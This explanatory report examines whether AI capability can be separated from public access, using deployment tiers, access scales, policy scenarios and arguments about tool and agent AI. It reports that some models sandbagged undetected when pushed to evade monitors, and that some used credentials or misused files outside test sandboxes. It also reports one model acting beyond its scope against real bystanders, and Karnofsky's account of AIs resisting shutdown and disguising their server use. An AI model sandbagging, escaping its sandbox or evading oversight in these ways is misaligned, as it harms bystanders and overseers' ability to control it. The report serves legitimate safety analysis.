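# Whether AI capability and broad access to it can be separated

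## What capability, access and a bounded tool mean

The developer of a powerful AI model can offer one form of it to the public and another to chosen customers. In June 2026 Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that divert some requests to a weaker model. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted. In September OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6 Astra. Paying ChatGPT customers were to get the model within days, but only "alpha testers" got its full hacking abilities. According to Fortune (2026), these testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

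Both companies are acting on the disputed view that someone can set what a model can do separately from what people get from it. Critics argue that an AI able to do most useful work could also escape human control, and that nobody could keep it a mere tool once everyone had it. Defenders answer that whoever deploys a model can still choose what to serve, to whom, when, and with which permissions. The dispute concerns both the danger that people may use the system to do harm and the danger that the system may act outside anyone's control. A measure that works against one may do nothing about the other.

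### Capability, safeguards and systems

*Capability* here means what a model can do when nothing in its deployment restricts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it slightly differently, as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Under that definition, a model behind a strict filter could count as less capable than the same model without one. Here the two are equally capable, and the filter is a *safeguard*, meaning a measure that keeps a deployed model from giving certain help. A safeguard may be trained refusal, where the developer trains the model to decline, or a separate classifier, an AI system that screens requests and blocks some of them.

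Nobody observes capability in this sense directly. A test result is closer to a lower bound, since better prompts or software around the model may bring out more. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors.

The model is only part of what people use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which adds components such as an interface or content filters. Capability is a property of the model. A *deployment choice* is a developer's decision about how to offer the finished model (its safeguards, users, timing and permissions), so it mostly concerns the system.

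### Tools, agents and the two dangers

A *bounded tool* is a system that does only the task it is given, within fixed permissions, and that people can check and stop. An *agent* is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions. Published definitions of "agent" usually include more, and both the Singapore Consensus and Bengio and colleagues add that an agent works with little or no human oversight. The definition here omits that condition because it would rule out any agent being a bounded tool, which would settle one of the main points in dispute by definition. Under the definitions used here, an agent that books travel within a spending cap, logs every step and stops on command would also be a bounded tool.

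Each condition can also fail on its own. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a version called GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", as the company put it in a quotation in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A model with this fault fails to do only the task it is set, even if it does that task well.

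*Misuse* is a person using an AI system to cause harm on purpose. *Loss of control* is an AI system acting against the intentions of those responsible for it, in a way they cannot readily stop or reverse. There is little agreement on how severe a case must be to count as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower threshold, at which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events from public sources, notes that the term technically covers both a chatbot bypassing a guardrail and a superintelligent agent gathering resources across the world, and treats loss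 of control as a matter of degree.

This report uses a definition that falls in the middle. An agent that moves through other people's computers for several days before its operators manage to stop it has escaped control, even if they later regain it, but a chatbot that gives one forbidden answer has not escaped control.

The same harmful cyber action can come from misuse or from misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against what people intend. The owner of a broken server may not be able to tell which one caused the damage. OpenAI writes that it strengthened Astra's protections against harmful cyber actions from either source.

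### People's access and the AI's own permissions

*Access* means which people can use a model, and in what form. *Permissions* are what its operators let the AI system itself read, run, spend or change. Everyday English uses "access" for both, and so do the documents in this field. When OpenAI writes that Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws "with the right tools and access", it means the model's access. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of possible futures from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), uses both senses in one table. Its axis for "Distribution and model access" is about people's access, while at the upper end of its adoption axis AI has "significant access and autonomy".

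Access and permissions can diverge. A free chatbot with no tools has very broad access but almost no permissions. A research agent inside an AI company may serve only a few dozen staff but hold credentials for the machines that train its successor. The research agent is an example of *internal use*, which means a developer running a model in its own work, before or without any release. A developer can also change permissions without changing access. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable systems in autumn 2026 and, as Bloomberg reports, resumed only after cutting the models off from the internet. That decision did not by itself change what customers could use.

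Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, offer a scale of autonomy that serves reasonably well as a scale of permissions:

- Level 0: the system only answers direct prompts.
- Level 1: it uses tools within a single turn, and a human confirms.
- Level 2: it carries out plans of several steps, with human checkpoints.
- Level 3: it works for extended periods with delegated authority over outside actions.
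- Level 4: it can acquire resources, start further agents or modify its own deployment.

The word "can" in the top level might mean either that the system is able to do these things or that someone lets it. A model may be able to start further agents but be deployed without the means to do so. If "can" refers to permission, the scale describes a setting that an operator chooses.

Who sets an AI's permissions depends on how people get access to it. In internal use, the developer sets them. When outside programmers send requests to a hosted model from their own software, they set many of its permissions, but the developer still sees the traffic. OpenAI, for example, says it monitors all tool-using work in Astra's external deployment for signs of misalignment. When people run a model on their own machines, they set all of its permissions. Wider access does not itself raise an AI's permissions,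 but it increases the number of people who can raise them.

### The access scale

Researchers have long treated release as a range of options. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes options from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio and colleagues use a seven-step version. Both sort releases mainly by what the developer provides, whether an app, a programming interface or a file. Neither has a separate step for *vetted access*, in which a developer lets only people or organisations it has checked use a less restricted model. Vetted access is central to the recent cases, so the scale below gives it a step and combines the several kinds of hosted service into one.

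| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer only | Its own staff and internal systems | Monitor all use; change, restrict or delete the model |
| Vetted users | Checked people and organisations | Monitor use by known customers; adjust safeguards for each group; revoke access |
| Public hosted service | Anyone who signs up, through the host's servers | Monitor traffic, limit its rate, patch safeguards, suspend accounts, retire the model |
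| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware | Publish a new version; ask hosting sites to take files down |
| Weights with code and data | Anyone with the hardware, who can also study and rework the training | The same, with less hold over what others build next |

Vetted customers face limits on how they may use a model. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Overview* restricts the programme to authorised defensive work on systems that customers own or have explicit authority to test, and the company's usage policies still apply. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* describes a narrower case, in which OpenAI gave a model built to find and exploit security flaws first to select customers in a tier for work such as penetration testing. A government may also decide who gets access. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved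 customers*, reports that OpenAI at first opened GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the US government had approved.

Hosted services also offer different kinds of access. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) without receiving the weights. In work that Toh and Jain cite, researchers used this kind of fine-tuning to remove a closed model's protections. Toh and Jain argue that the host can detect such an attack and revoke the resulting model.

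The sharpest divide between forms of access is between a hosted service and a downloadable model. *Open weights* are model parameters, the numbers that training produces, which anyone can download, run and alter. Toh and Jain list what a host can do (monitor, throttle, investigate, patch, revoke, discontinue) and note that it loses all of these abilities over any copy that leaves its servers. Bengio and colleagues call such a release irreversible. They acknowledge that removing a model from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face significantly hinders casual malicious users, but say a motivated one can still find a copy elsewhere.

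A developer can withdraw and restore access to a model only while others don't have copies of its weights. Days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic took both offline to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, O'Brien reports, the government allowed a small group of defenders to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic later announced that both models were available again.

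Models can also move down the scale without anyone deciding to release them. Thieves may copy the weights, or a competitor may use *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. A hosted service is enough for distillation. The scale measures only what people may obtain, which is not always what they can use. *Beyond Release* (2025) divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability and utility. Someone who has a model file but can't afford a computer large enough to run it can make little use of it.

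### Capability and access as two variables

The UK government has written future scenarios that assume capability and access can vary separately. GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts for *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which is based on work from 2023, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on several uncertainties. The 2026 edition does the same with new evidence.

| Scenario | Edition | Capability | Access | Safety or security |
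|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 2025 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 2025 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| AI "Wild West" | 2025 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 2025 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| AI Disappoints | 2025 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Slow Burn | 2026 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Open Frontier | 2026 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 2026 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 2026 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
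| Take-Off | 2026 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The older set of scenarios began as 32 combinations of high and low values. Those judged implausible or incoherent were removed, and experts voted on the remaining 13. The scenarios left after this process include top capability with both the widest and the narrowest access. In the newer set, no scenario that scores above 1 on capability scores above 3 on access. GO-Science does not say that such a future is impossible, and it gives no probabilities.

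In the 2026 edition, the access column reflects how many people can use AI, but also how many firms compete at the frontier, what they charge, and how far open models trail closed ones. Transformation Economy scores 1 because two American companies dominate, although in that future AI is affordable for most purposes and nearly everybody uses it. The last column likewise combines malicious use with systems that evade control. Knife's Edge and Take-Off have the same capability and nearly the same access but score 4 and 1 on safety, so the number of people who can use the model does not explain the difference.

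Toh and Jain express the separation between capability and access as a rule, X ≤ B(C, A, D, S). X is the breadth of access, from 0 (none) to 1 (anyone may download the model anonymously), C is capability, A is autonomy, D is the consequences of error or abuse in the field of use, and S is demonstrated safety. The limit B must never rise as C, A or D rises, and must never fall as S rises. It reaches zero at a ceiling on capability, beyond which they argue nobody should build at all. The rule describes what regulators should permit, but it doesn't show that anyone can keep access within the limit. Toh and Jain concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless, so access could still rise with capability even though the rule treats them as separate variables.

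Modest capability with wide access can last without enforcement. High capability with open weights also lasts, because nobody can recall the copies. High capability with narrow access takes constant work to maintain. A particular ability may stay scarce only briefly. The public trails the frontier by about six months in Take-Off, open models trail by around 18 months in Transformation Economy, and Bengio and colleagues put the real gap between leading closed and open models at under a year in early 2026. Yet the newest models might stay restricted indefinitely, with a newer one replacing each model that becomes widely available. Whether the length of the lag or the continuing restriction matters more depends on whether someone fears one specific ability or whatever is most advanced.

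### The argument against separation

Critics of separation do not all argue alike, but the case comes down to four premises:

1. An AI that can do most work can also threaten human control, because the skills overlap: writing software, finding its flaws, planning over long stretches, dealing with people.
2. Its value comes from acting with little supervision, so it will not stay a tool. Each pause for human approval costs time, and a competitor can gain by dropping it.
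3. Once it is widely available, nobody can hold every user to the bounded form. Most people may keep the limits on, but some will take them off.
4. Withholding it fails, either because others catch up or because the danger exists before release.

If the first three premises hold, wide release puts human control at risk. The fourth is meant to answer the obvious objection that the model could be kept from the public. Its first part is that others will catch up, in which case a restriction delays the risk and the dispute is over how long. Its second part is that the danger exists before release. Access and the premise about users then hardly matter to loss of control, since a system that nobody outside the company has used could already be the problem. Take-Off describes this second case. The public gets older systems, while the leading one is held by a public-private partnership and resists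 control anyway.

The scenarios leave the premise about supervision open. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, but people stay "in the loop" for most tasks in the first, while economic pressure pushes them out in the second. Open Frontier illustrates the premise about users most clearly. It has the lowest capability score and open models are everywhere, yet rogue systems still occasionally evade shutdown. GO-Science wrote the scenarios to test policies, so they show what its experts found coherent but are not evidence of what will happen.

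### What deployment can vary

The opposing thesis grants that a model may be dangerous when nothing holds it back. It holds that a developer, or a government leaning on one, can still vary:

- the help the model gives, through trained refusals, classifiers, or a weaker model that answers in its place;
- the users, from the developer's own staff to vetted organisations to the public;
- the timing. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying customers and outside programmers "in the coming days", according to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026);
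- the form, meaning a service on the developer's servers or a file that people keep;
- the system's permissions, including its tools, its internet connection, its budget, how long it may run, and which actions wait for a human;
- the monitoring, and what follows from it. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from its Mythos-class models so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests, and a host that finds abuse can close the account.

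On this view, a developer can give many people access to a bounded version and only a few access to the full one, and can shift the line between the two as evidence comes in. Refusals, vetting and staged release mainly address misuse. Permissions and monitoring address the danger that a system might escape its operators' control while still inside the company that built it.

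## Does the ability to do most work bring the ability to escape control?

To escape its operators, an AI system first has to reach files, machines or networks that they meant to keep from it, and one overlooked flaw may be enough. Staying out is harder, because the system needs somewhere to run, a way to pay for or steal computing power, and a way to avoid notice while people look for it. Critics of separation hold that an AI able to do most paid work would have the skills to do both.

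### The skills that work and escape share

| Ability | Use in long paid work | Use in evading operators |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Splitting a project of several days into steps and keeping to the goal | Little for slipping through an open door, a great deal for staying out |
| Writing code and finding its flaws | Software, data analysis, security testing | Getting out of a well-built container |
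| Using computers | Handling files, browsers and accounts | Needed throughout |
| Persuading people | Sales, management, dealing with clients | Finding someone to rent a server or sign a contract |
| Recovering from errors | Noticing a corrupt file and fixing it | Needed, with less room for error, since one visible mistake may end the attempt |
| Concealment | Hardly any honest job needs it | Staying out |

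Of the abilities that could help a system escape control, persuasion is the least connected to doing work. A system could do a great deal of engineering or bookkeeping, or escape a badly built container, without persuading anyone to do anything.

The evidence so far suggests that AI systems can become better at concealment without being trained for it, so a developer may not be able to build a capable worker that is bad at hiding. Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was better at concealment than earlier Claude models in several evaluations, especially when overseers could not see its reasoning. Anthropic adds in the same passage, quoted in Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, that the model's absolute scores on new tests of covert action were low.

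Developers may be able to hold back some abilities while others grow. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that, during training, Anthropic limited the model's gains in certain kinds of AI research, such as speeding up the code that runs on AI chips. The company says that performance in those areas stayed roughly level with its Opus 5.5 model and that general coding did not suffer. But these are specialist skills that few customers would miss. A developer probably could not limit planning or error recovery in the same way and still sell a system that finishes long projects.

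### Carlsmith's account of the dangerous kind of system

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to say exactly which systems could threaten human control in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021. He is concerned with systems that have three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power when done at that level, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or business and military strategy.
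- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

A system that can do useful work would also need strategic awareness to try to escape control. A system that schedules deliveries with no notion that someone could switch it off has no reason to prevent that. Carlsmith expects much useful work to require both planning and strategic awareness. For example, a system that runs a business has to understand money, institutions and people, and an accurate picture of these will probably include the system's own place among them. He also thinks both properties might emerge as by-products of training for something else, but he allows that narrower systems might do many jobs without them.

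The worry about control arises because money, computing resources and freedom from interference help with almost any objective. A strategically aware planner whose objectives are slightly wrong may therefore have reason to seek these forms of power, even if nobody trained it to want them.

Carlsmith treats all this as the beginning of an argument and gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps hold. He gave 65% to such systems being possible and affordable by 2070, 80% to people having strong incentives to build them, and 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. He then gave 65% to some deployed systems seeking power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage, 40% to this growing until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone, and 95% to that outcome being an existential catastrophe. The product is about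 5%, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. These are one person's judgements, and small changes to several of them would change the total a lot. Separating the steps still matters for the first premise, because someone could accept that systems able to do most work will be able to escape control and think it unlikely that they will.

Carlsmith groups remedies by whether they control a system's capabilities, its objectives or its circumstances. The same division helps sort the evidence. *Ability* is whether a system could evade its operators if it tried. *Tendency* is how readily it tries when it has the chance. *Opportunity* is whether it has that chance, through the permissions people grant and the flaws they overlook. An escape needs all three, and we can infer little about one from measuring another.

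### How much paid work AI systems can do

The most direct measure of AI's ability to do work comes from Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*. They bought finished projects from professional freelancers, mostly on Upwork, and gave AI agents the same briefs and input files. The index has 240 projects in fields including architecture, game development, product design, video and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Three evaluators compared each AI result with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that passed.

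When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5 and 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the failures were basic. Evaluators rated 45.6% of the results as poor in quality and 35.7% as incomplete, and 17.6% had corrupted files. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents being unable to check and fix their own work, especially when the work was visual.

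Thirteen months later, Anthropic's product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed an automation rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model. It also listed 21.3% for Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released in September. These are a developer's figures for its own models and a rival's, so they deserve some caution. But even if the true rates are much lower, the 2025 scores are no longer a useful guide to what AI can do.

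A rate of 41.3% is short of most work, and the index covers only part of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to a client or working in a team, as well as physical work and jobs whose results take time to appear. An agent could therefore score 100% without showing that it can persuade anyone. The index also doesn't test whether an agent can hide what it is doing.

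The index also counts skills that escape doesn't need. A system that draws an unusable floor plan fails an architecture project, but that failure doesn't stop it from escaping a container. Escape mostly takes text, code and computer use, which are what current models do best, while software is only a small part of real freelance work. So models may gain the skills to escape well before the skills to do most jobs, which is earlier than the premise implies. This fits the record of 2026, when Astra completed about a fifth of the projects but OpenAI already credited it with finding and exploiting unknown security flaws. A developer that waited until a model could do most work before tightening its controls would probably be late.

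### Karnofsky's calculation

Breaking out of one machine falls far short of threatening human control in general. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tries to show with numbers how AI could get from one to the other. Others had argued that a superintelligent system could overpower humanity by out-thinking it. Karnofsky instead assumes a system that can do roughly what a remote worker can, and asks how many copies its developer could run.

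His inputs come from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing power such a system would need. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. Then

10^30 ÷ 10^14 per second = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years.

The developer could run about 300 million copies of the AI for a year each with the amount of computing used to train it. That is equal to around 6% of the world's working-age population, and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, or research how to run more copies on the hardware they have.

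The result depends on training taking vastly more computation than running. Karnofsky chose figures for a system arriving around 2036, with the computation needed to run it at about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. If running each copy took ten times as much computation and training took the same amount, the result would be 30 million copies. He notes that using her central estimates throughout would give a larger total, because the training figure would rise too. Many present-day systems do better work when they use more computation on each task, so getting the best work from every copy would mean running fewer copies. Anthropic's 41.3%, for example, came from a "high effort" setting.

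An error of a factor of ten would barely weaken the argument, though, because 30 million skilled workers acting together would still be formidable. The argument depends more on whether they would act together. Karnofsky stipulates, for the sake of argument, that the systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the question of why they would to other essays, so his argument addresses their ability but not their tendency. He also says little about how they would be organised. Hundreds of millions of workers appearing within a year would need tasks, tools and a way to coordinate their work, and human institutions have never absorbed anything like that number so fast.

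Karnofsky gives more attention to opportunity. He argues that AIs could keep the owners of the servers they run on from turning them off, either by recruiting human allies to rent property for them or by making a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. He expects people to do most of the spreading themselves, because using AI is profitable. If people ran very few copies, he thinks a single system that broke into enough servers could still multiply, because there would be plenty of unused computing power. This second scenario requires much greater hacking skill than the first, and the system would have to avoid detection when it was weakest.

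### What models do when there is a way out

Developers can test whether a model tends to escape by giving it the chance. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tested it on more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that the company had deliberately weakened. In most scenarios, an agent could complete its task only by escaping, so behaving well meant failing the task. Help Net Security reports how often each model used credentials or files outside the sandbox, and the table below lists those rates alongside Anthropic's figures for the Remote Labor Index.

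| Underlying model | Remote Labor Index | Used material outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | — | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | — | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 / Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 can do about the same amount of paid work, yet one took what lay outside its limits more than six times as often as the other. Mythos 5.2 can do roughly twice as much work as either and has the lowest rate of all. So this behaviour doesn't simply increase with the ability to do work.

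Later the same month, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described an Anthropic test that followed the same pattern. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* gives the details. The researchers built 26 sandboxes, each with an easily found mistake or flaw, so that the results would depend more on a model's choices than on its skill. They gave the agent a routine maintenance task. Some messages told it to look everywhere or stressed urgency, but none gave it permission to leave the sandbox.

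O'Rahilly and Kaviani measured how often models reached outside separately from how often they misused what was there. The newest models still looked outside, or tried to, in a fifth to a third of the scenarios, but they misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. "Misuse" here means use that any reasonable reading of the task would forbid. That standard may be stricter than the earlier test's, which would explain the lower numbers.

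Clubic describes a typical case in which an agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it, believing that its task allows this. The researchers take this as a sign that the model puts its task ahead of security. This fault differs from the one Carlsmith fears, where a system seeks power to serve its own objectives. The difference matters for interpreting the falling rates, because training may have taught the models to respect boundaries during maintenance work without changing what they would do when much more was at stake.

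The models also went outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the researchers described it to them and gave them six rules, including one to stop and report when a task needed access they didn't have. With these instructions, the newest models went outside in about 2% of cases or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. The same instructions can therefore nearly eliminate the problem in one model and leave it serious in another.

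### Suspicion of being tested

Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Clubic reports that the four newest models raised the possibility of a test in 43% to 67% of cases in the Siren scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The researchers don't know whether the newer models' caution comes from this suspicion or from training.

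If suspicion had prevented every misuse in the scenarios where a new model voiced it, and the model had behaved just like Mythos 5 in the remaining 33% to 57%, the overall misuse rate would have been roughly 8% to 15%. The actual rate was below 2%, so voiced suspicion cannot easily explain the whole drop.

That conclusion may not hold, for two reasons. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and it may suspect a test most often in the scenarios where misuse is most tempting, as an earlier model, Mythos Preview, did. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural suite, that model privately considered that it might be in a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the share spiked in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy.

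Anthropic has also looked for unspoken awareness of being tested. Using tools that read a model's internal states, its investigators found that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, in direction or size. The objection is fair, because a count of transcripts in which the model suspected a test doesn't show how far to discount the 3.1%. To find out, someone would have to suppress the suspicion, or make the scenarios more convincing, and see whether that rate rises.

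### Unrequested actions outside a staged test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally produced a different kind of evidence in cybersecurity evaluations of Mythos 5, which it reported on in August 2026. The model's task was confined to a simulated network, but the model also had a live internet connection and ran without the public models' cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

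Nine in 43 is about 21%, close to the rate at which the same model misused what it found in Siren. The sample is small and the two tasks are very different, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, the result makes it harder to dismiss the sandbox figures as a product of artificial temptations. There has been no comparable trial of Mythos 5.2 with real bystanders, nor should there be, so the evidence for this newest model comes mostly from staged tests.

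AISI had deliberately switched on the internet connection, as it normally did for such tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which a configuration error had connected Claude models to the open internet although their instructions said they were in a closed simulation. In all five cases, the models' tendencies and abilities led to harm because people had given them the opportunity.

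### Whether falling rates separate capability from danger

The sandbox results show that a developer can make a model more capable and less inclined to overstep at the same time. Clubic reports that Mythos 5.2 turned to outside resources less and less over the course of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). That counts against a strong version of the first premise, in which every gain in useful ability brings more dangerous behaviour.

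Mythos 5.2 is better than Mythos 5.1 at finding ways to escape control, but less likely to use them. On Anthropic's test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities, it found 89.6%, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. A developer who relies on the model being less likely to escape is depending only on its tendency, which is harder to measure than its ability and easier to change. Anyone who can retrain the model can bring the old behaviour back, because further training can undo the effects of earlier training.

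Low rates of misuse are also less reassuring as use grows. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) points out that the Siren figures don't estimate how often models misbehave in everyday use, because the researchers gave every sandbox a flaw and something useful beyond it. But if a million agent sessions did run into such a situation, a rate of 0.6% to 1.6% would mean 6,000 to 16,000 cases of misuse. Most would probably be trivial. With the populations that Karnofsky imagines, rare behaviour would happen daily, and safety would depend on how bad the worst cases were.

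### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the starting point of this argument by distinguishing capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. An extremely capable system may still have little power, because people decide what to connect it to and which decisions to hand over. Narayanan and Kapoor find it implausible that a business would put a system in charge of anything important before it had proved reliable on lesser tasks. They would rather keep systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power than depend on getting the systems' objectives right, and they suggest familiar methods such as monitoring, circuit breakers, and the security principle of granting only the permissions a job requires.

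The usual reply is that people grant power because they benefit from doing so. Karnofsky expects AI to spread through companies, and eventually into military equipment, for this reason. O'Rahilly and Kaviani make a more modest point, that each permission makes an agent more useful and also increases the potential repercussions of a mistake. An agent that does 29-hour projects for clients needs their files, their software and often their accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that incentives matter but think they also punish carelessness. They cite self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records fell behind or left the business. That works best when the company pays for its own accidents. When the damage falls on strangers, Narayanan and Kapoor look to regulation.

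Both sides could cite the AISI case. AISI chose to give the model internet access, and Anthropic writes that such access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber testing. This is the kind of institutional learning that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But the model's skill let it do more with that access than the testers had intended, which gave it power over bystanders that AISI never chose to grant.

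The distinction between capability and power starts to blur here, because the same permission gives a more capable system more power. A weak chatbot can use an internet connection to look things up, while a strong hacking model can use it to break into other people's computers. According to Exame, Anthropic warns in its guidance for agents that permission to connect to a site covers anything the system might do there, including things the operator never considered. As Narayanan and Kapoor say, people decide which permissions to grant. But to decide well, they need to know what the model could do with each one, and they know least about this when the model is new.

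## Can such a system be kept a tool?

An operator who knew exactly what a model could do with each permission might still grant too many, because withholding them costs money. The second premise of the case against separation is that an AI is worth most when it works with little supervision, so competition will push people to stop supervising it. People began arguing about this years before anyone could buy an AI agent.

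### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted a critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, on the forum LessWrong. The institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied the danger of AI that surpasses people. Karnofsky thought its staff had neglected the option of building AI as a tool, which he saw as a fairly simple way to reduce that danger.

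His example was Google Maps. The program finds routes far better than people do, but it only scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the suggestion can ignore it or change the settings, and the program has no goal that tricking anyone would serve.

According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given the available data. An agent then performs that action, while a tool shows the user the action, its probable results, and the alternatives. On this account, the calculation can be just as powerful in a tool, and the developer leaves out only the step of acting.

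Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, answered a month later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Drivers can judge a route because they know what matters about routes and a map can show it. A plan for curing a disease has countless effects, and nobody could read a full list of them. The program would have to pick out the effects people care about and describe them in a way that leaves people with a true picture. Yudkowsky thought this would take much of the same understanding of human values that a safe agent would need, so building a tool would not avoid the hard problem of giving a program that understanding.

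Language models have weakened part of this objection, because they learn a good deal from human writing about what people care about and can usually summarise a plan sensibly. But the objection still applies wherever the user can't tell whether the summary is true.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the question in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he sorted advanced systems into four types:

- An oracle answers questions.
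- A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one.
- A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-term goals in the world.
- A tool is software that nobody designed to pursue goals at all.

Bostrom doubted that very capable tools would be safe. Powerful software often works by searching through a huge number of candidate solutions, and the search may find one that its designers would never have allowed. He described an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the usual capacitor. The winning circuit was a makeshift radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. Bostrom worried that a much stronger search might produce plans that similarly violated unstated limits, or that the search itself might come to involve planning, for example about how to get more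 computing power.

The radio shows that software without goals can still cross a boundary that its makers took for granted. But it doesn't show that tools are as dangerous as agents, because the researchers could examine the odd circuit before anyone relied on it. People can inspect a tool's output before relying on it, but whether they do depends largely on how much effort that takes.

### Why developers build agents anyway

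The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will beat tools for two reasons. First, agents are faster. A system that needs a person to approve each recommendation can work only at that person's pace, so in a business like share trading it will lose to a program that places its own orders. Second, acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses which data to look at, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem will learn more from the same effort than one that takes whatever it is given. Forbidding these choices therefore makes the system's advice worse as well as slower.

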